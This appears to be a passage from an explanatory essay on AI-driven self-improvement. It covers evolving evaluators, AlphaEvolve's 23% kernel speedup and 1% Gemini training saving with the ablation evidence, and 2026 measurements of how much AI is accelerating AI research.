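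Iacob and colleagues compared this with a combination of the Hyperagents design and the Huxley-Gödel search, which kept its evaluators fixed. On held-out tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects, the new system scored 82.1% and the comparison system 75.0%. Both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. The model alone scored 68.8% at that setting and 83.0% at the high setting, so raising the setting helped about as much as adding the evolved scaffold. Combining the scaffold with the high setting raised the score further, to 85.7%. On Polyglot, the evolving evaluator gave a smaller advantage, 71.7% against 69.9%.

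The method may matter more for work that has no automatic test. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the research papers written by the best agent and 21.8% of those written by the comparison system. Finding the best agent took about five times as much computation as the comparison system, but another agent reached 38.8% with roughly equal computation. One reviewer came from the new system's own search, but without it the rates are still 43.7% and 25.7%. No humans reviewed the papers, so these figures measure acceptance by AI reviewers rather than scientific quality.

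People still supplied the examples with known answers, and the software that ran the search and scoring stayed fixed. The University of Cambridge announced the work in July 2026 in *The Red Queen hypothesis*, where the team called it preliminary and said longer searches were needed to learn how far it could go. The comparison system could also rewrite its own improver, so these experiments show the value of changing the evaluator but don't newly test whether self-improvement itself helps.

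## How much did AlphaEvolve speed up the making of its own successor?

AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by about 1% by speeding up one small program that training uses constantly. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write code, so the saving helps produce the next version of its own underlying model. STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the software around a frozen model, whereas AlphaEvolve sped up model training but left most of its own software unchanged.

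### How the search works

AlphaEvolve runs an evolutionary search over programs, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, set out step by step:

1. People write a starting program, mark the parts that may change, and supply an evaluator that returns one or more scores. The starting program has to run, but it can be crude.
2. AlphaEvolve draws a parent and several other earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt, usually with their scores. People can add equations, advice or research papers.
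3. A Gemini model replies with edits. Each edit names a passage of the parent's code and gives the text that should replace it.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the result.
5. Promising programs enter the database with their scores, and later prompts draw on them.

The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro to supply occasional better ones. The evaluator could test programs in stages and drop weak ones early. AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of replies from its models, while FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, used millions. With so few candidates, AlphaEvolve could use around 100 hours of computing to test each one. FunSearch needed programs that one processor could score within 20 minutes.

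AlphaEvolve edits whatever program people give it, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code. The only part of itself that AlphaEvolve can change is its prompts, because the model can suggest instructions for future prompts, which evolve in a second database alongside the programs. People set the search procedure, the evaluator and the models' weights, and AlphaEvolve doesn't change them.

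Some of the programs that AlphaEvolve evolves are search programs. On many mathematical problems, each candidate program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. These programs search for things like better arrangements of spheres and don't try to improve AlphaEvolve itself.

### The Gemini kernel

Training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. A kernel is a small, heavily used program that carries out one such operation on an AI chip. The matrices are too large for the chip's fastest memory, so the kernel multiplies them in smaller pieces called tiles. Tiles that are too large don't fit in that memory, but tiles that are too small make the chip waste time moving data. The best size depends on the chip, the shapes of the matrices, and the operations that run alongside the multiplication.

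Google's engineers could choose tile sizes by running an automatic search, but every new shape required another search and another interruption. They could also write a heuristic, a rule that picks a size for any shape, but this took specialists months. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write the heuristic.

The AlphaEvolve team collected the matrix shapes that users of the kernel needed and split them in half. AlphaEvolve used one half to tune the rule for dividing up the kernel's work, timing the kernel on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The team used the other half to check whether the finished rule also worked on shapes that the search had not used. A rule could make the kernel slow but could not make its results wrong, because it changed only how the kernel divided the work.

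The winning rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did. Google used it to train Gemini, and training time fell by 1%. According to Novikov and colleagues, the job took days of automated experiments instead of several months of engineering. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the engineering time as weeks.

These two percentages show how much of training the kernel accounted for. If the kernel took a fraction f of training time and now runs 1.23 times as fast, then

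f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

and f is about 0.053. The kernel therefore took roughly 5% of training time, so even a kernel that finished instantly would save only about 5%. The estimate is rough because the published 1% is a round number. A true saving of between 0.5% and 1.5% would put the kernel's share between 3% and 8%.

Each further speedup of the same kernel would save less training time. If every new Gemini made the kernel another 23% faster, the savings would be 1%, 0.81%, 0.66% and so on, as shares of the original training time. In the formula for compounding gains, r is 0.81, so the total saving would level off at about 5%. To save more, AlphaEvolve would have to keep finding other parts of training to speed up.

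A 1% saving in training time ends a 100-day run one day early or allows 1% more training. Neither would make the next Gemini noticeably better at writing kernels. Novikov and colleagues called such gains moderate and expected them to take months to feed back into the next AlphaEvolve.

Saving engineers' time could matter more. A team that can tune a kernel in days can adapt to a new chip sooner and try more ideas, though Google has given no estimate of how much this speeds up its research.

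AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of single numbers, where the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs 49. The faster kernel came from the tiling rule, which leaves the arithmetic unchanged, and not from this discovery.

### Other savings at Google

Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve how its data centers assign jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory can't take more work, even if its processors are idle. An early version of AlphaEvolve wrote a seven-line function that ranks the available machines for each job. This function recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. All of Google's services share that capacity, so only part of the gain goes to Gemini.

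AlphaEvolve also sped up one version of an attention kernel by 32%. Attention is the operation by which a language model relates each word to the others. This version was used to run a finished model for users, so the speedup reduced the computing time needed to run the model but didn't shorten training.

AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU. Software used later in the design process independently found the same bits, so the chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

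A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. AlphaEvolve had also taken two days to find better cache replacement policies, the rules for what to remove from fast memory when it fills up. Earlier efforts had taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it doesn't show whether the 1% had grown.

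All these figures come from Google, which now offers AlphaEvolve commercially. Outsiders cannot time a Gemini training run, so nobody has independently checked the figures. They are modest enough to be believable, and Google says it uses the tiling and scheduling rules in production.

### How much did the evolutionary search contribute?

A capable model might have found a good tiling rule without any evolution. Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to test them, but they did this on mathematical problems, not on the kernel.

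| Part removed | What replaced it | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Repeated requests to improve the same starting program | Matrix multiplication, sphere packing |
| Background in the prompt | No added context | Matrix multiplication, sphere packing |
| Evolving prompts | Fixed prompts | Matrix multiplication |
| Whole-file editing | Changes to one function only | Matrix multiplication |
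| Mix of large and small models | One small model | Matrix multiplication |

The sphere-packing task is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Removing any of the tested parts of AlphaEvolve lowered the scores. Novikov and colleagues plot the results against the computing budget, with three runs per setting, and call each part's contribution significant.

The test of evolution used a weak baseline, because the version without evolution started from the original program every time. The tests did not include a simple loop that keeps the best program so far and asks for improvements to it, which would have been a stronger baseline. The results are good evidence that building on earlier programs helps, but not that the search needs a large, varied database.

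*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, a paper from February 2026, gives reason to doubt that evolutionary search adds much over simpler methods. The greedy loop in the STOP experiments is another reason for caution.

People also contributed a good deal. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve set records, and advised on how to present them to the system. Researchers improved the results for some matrix sizes by putting their own ideas into the starting program. In the kernel project, engineers had already decided to improve the tiling and to score it by running time.

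The comparison with a small model matters most for self-improvement because it suggests that a better Gemini makes a better AlphaEvolve. If so, AlphaEvolve could improve itself by helping to improve Gemini. But the gap between a small model and a mix that includes a large one is probably far wider than any that 1% more training could produce.

### Does success on machine-scored tasks carry over to research?

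AlphaEvolve needs a score that a computer can calculate, and Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out work requiring manual experiments. Kernels suit the method unusually well because timing one on a chip takes moments and a faster one is plainly better. A system could be excellent at tuning kernels without contributing to other parts of research, such as deciding which question to ask, noticing that a measurement is misleading, or pursuing an idea whose value may not be clear for months.

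Much of AI development can be scored. Engineers can measure training speed, memory use and how well a model predicts text. An AlphaEvolve evaluator can train a model and test it, and a language model can grade qualities that are hard to calculate, such as whether a program is simple. Automating the measurable work also gives researchers more time for everything else.

I find neither side's case complete without a measure of the bottleneck.

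If judgement about what to try takes up most of a laboratory's time, automating the rest helps only a little, for the same reason that the kernel's saving is limited to 5%. The computing an experiment needs also limits how far the reply applies. A hundred hours of computing is enough to test a kernel or train a modest model, but not to train a new Gemini, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

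### AI's part in training better models by late 2026

By late 2026, AI was doing far more for AI development than tuning kernels, but its share of the progress was hard to measure. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published new evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the company's record of progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki proposed it as a measure that laboratories could share for safety purposes.

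The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct next token, which is a word or piece of a word (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower scores are better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 40% and 47% for the correct token.

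In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about a year at the new rate and would have taken nearly seven years at the old one.

The curve plots scores against dates, so it cannot show why progress sped up. Raschka would have liked to see scores plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods. Even that plot would not separate AI's ideas from people's. Pachocki's post suggests that the most dramatic effect, an avalanche of pretraining advances, has not happened yet but could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

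gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a more ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with computing power to spare. gw treats this as the default explanation, not an established fact. The scores fit it fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began improving quickly with GPT-5.3.

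Pretraining is also only part of the work. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve in reply and noted that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability show no break to match OpenAI's.

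METR has more direct evidence from Anthropic, where a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, with 1.4 times when other companies' models were included. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the doubt about machine-scored work applies here too.

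Readers cannot check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that began in 2024, proposes a different cause. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have had the same breakthrough later.

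If METR is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, without having seen the redacted evidence. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If each had supplied half of the earlier growth and computing power kept growing at its old pace, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better methods need labor and experiments. If those matter equally, tripling the pace of improvement takes nine times the labor. Cotra's range for labor is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because the easier discoveries run out.

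The kernel project shows the same pattern on a small scale. It cut months of work to days and reduced training time by 1%. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, efficiency rose about 1.9-fold a year, and a 1% saving equals about six days of progress at that rate.
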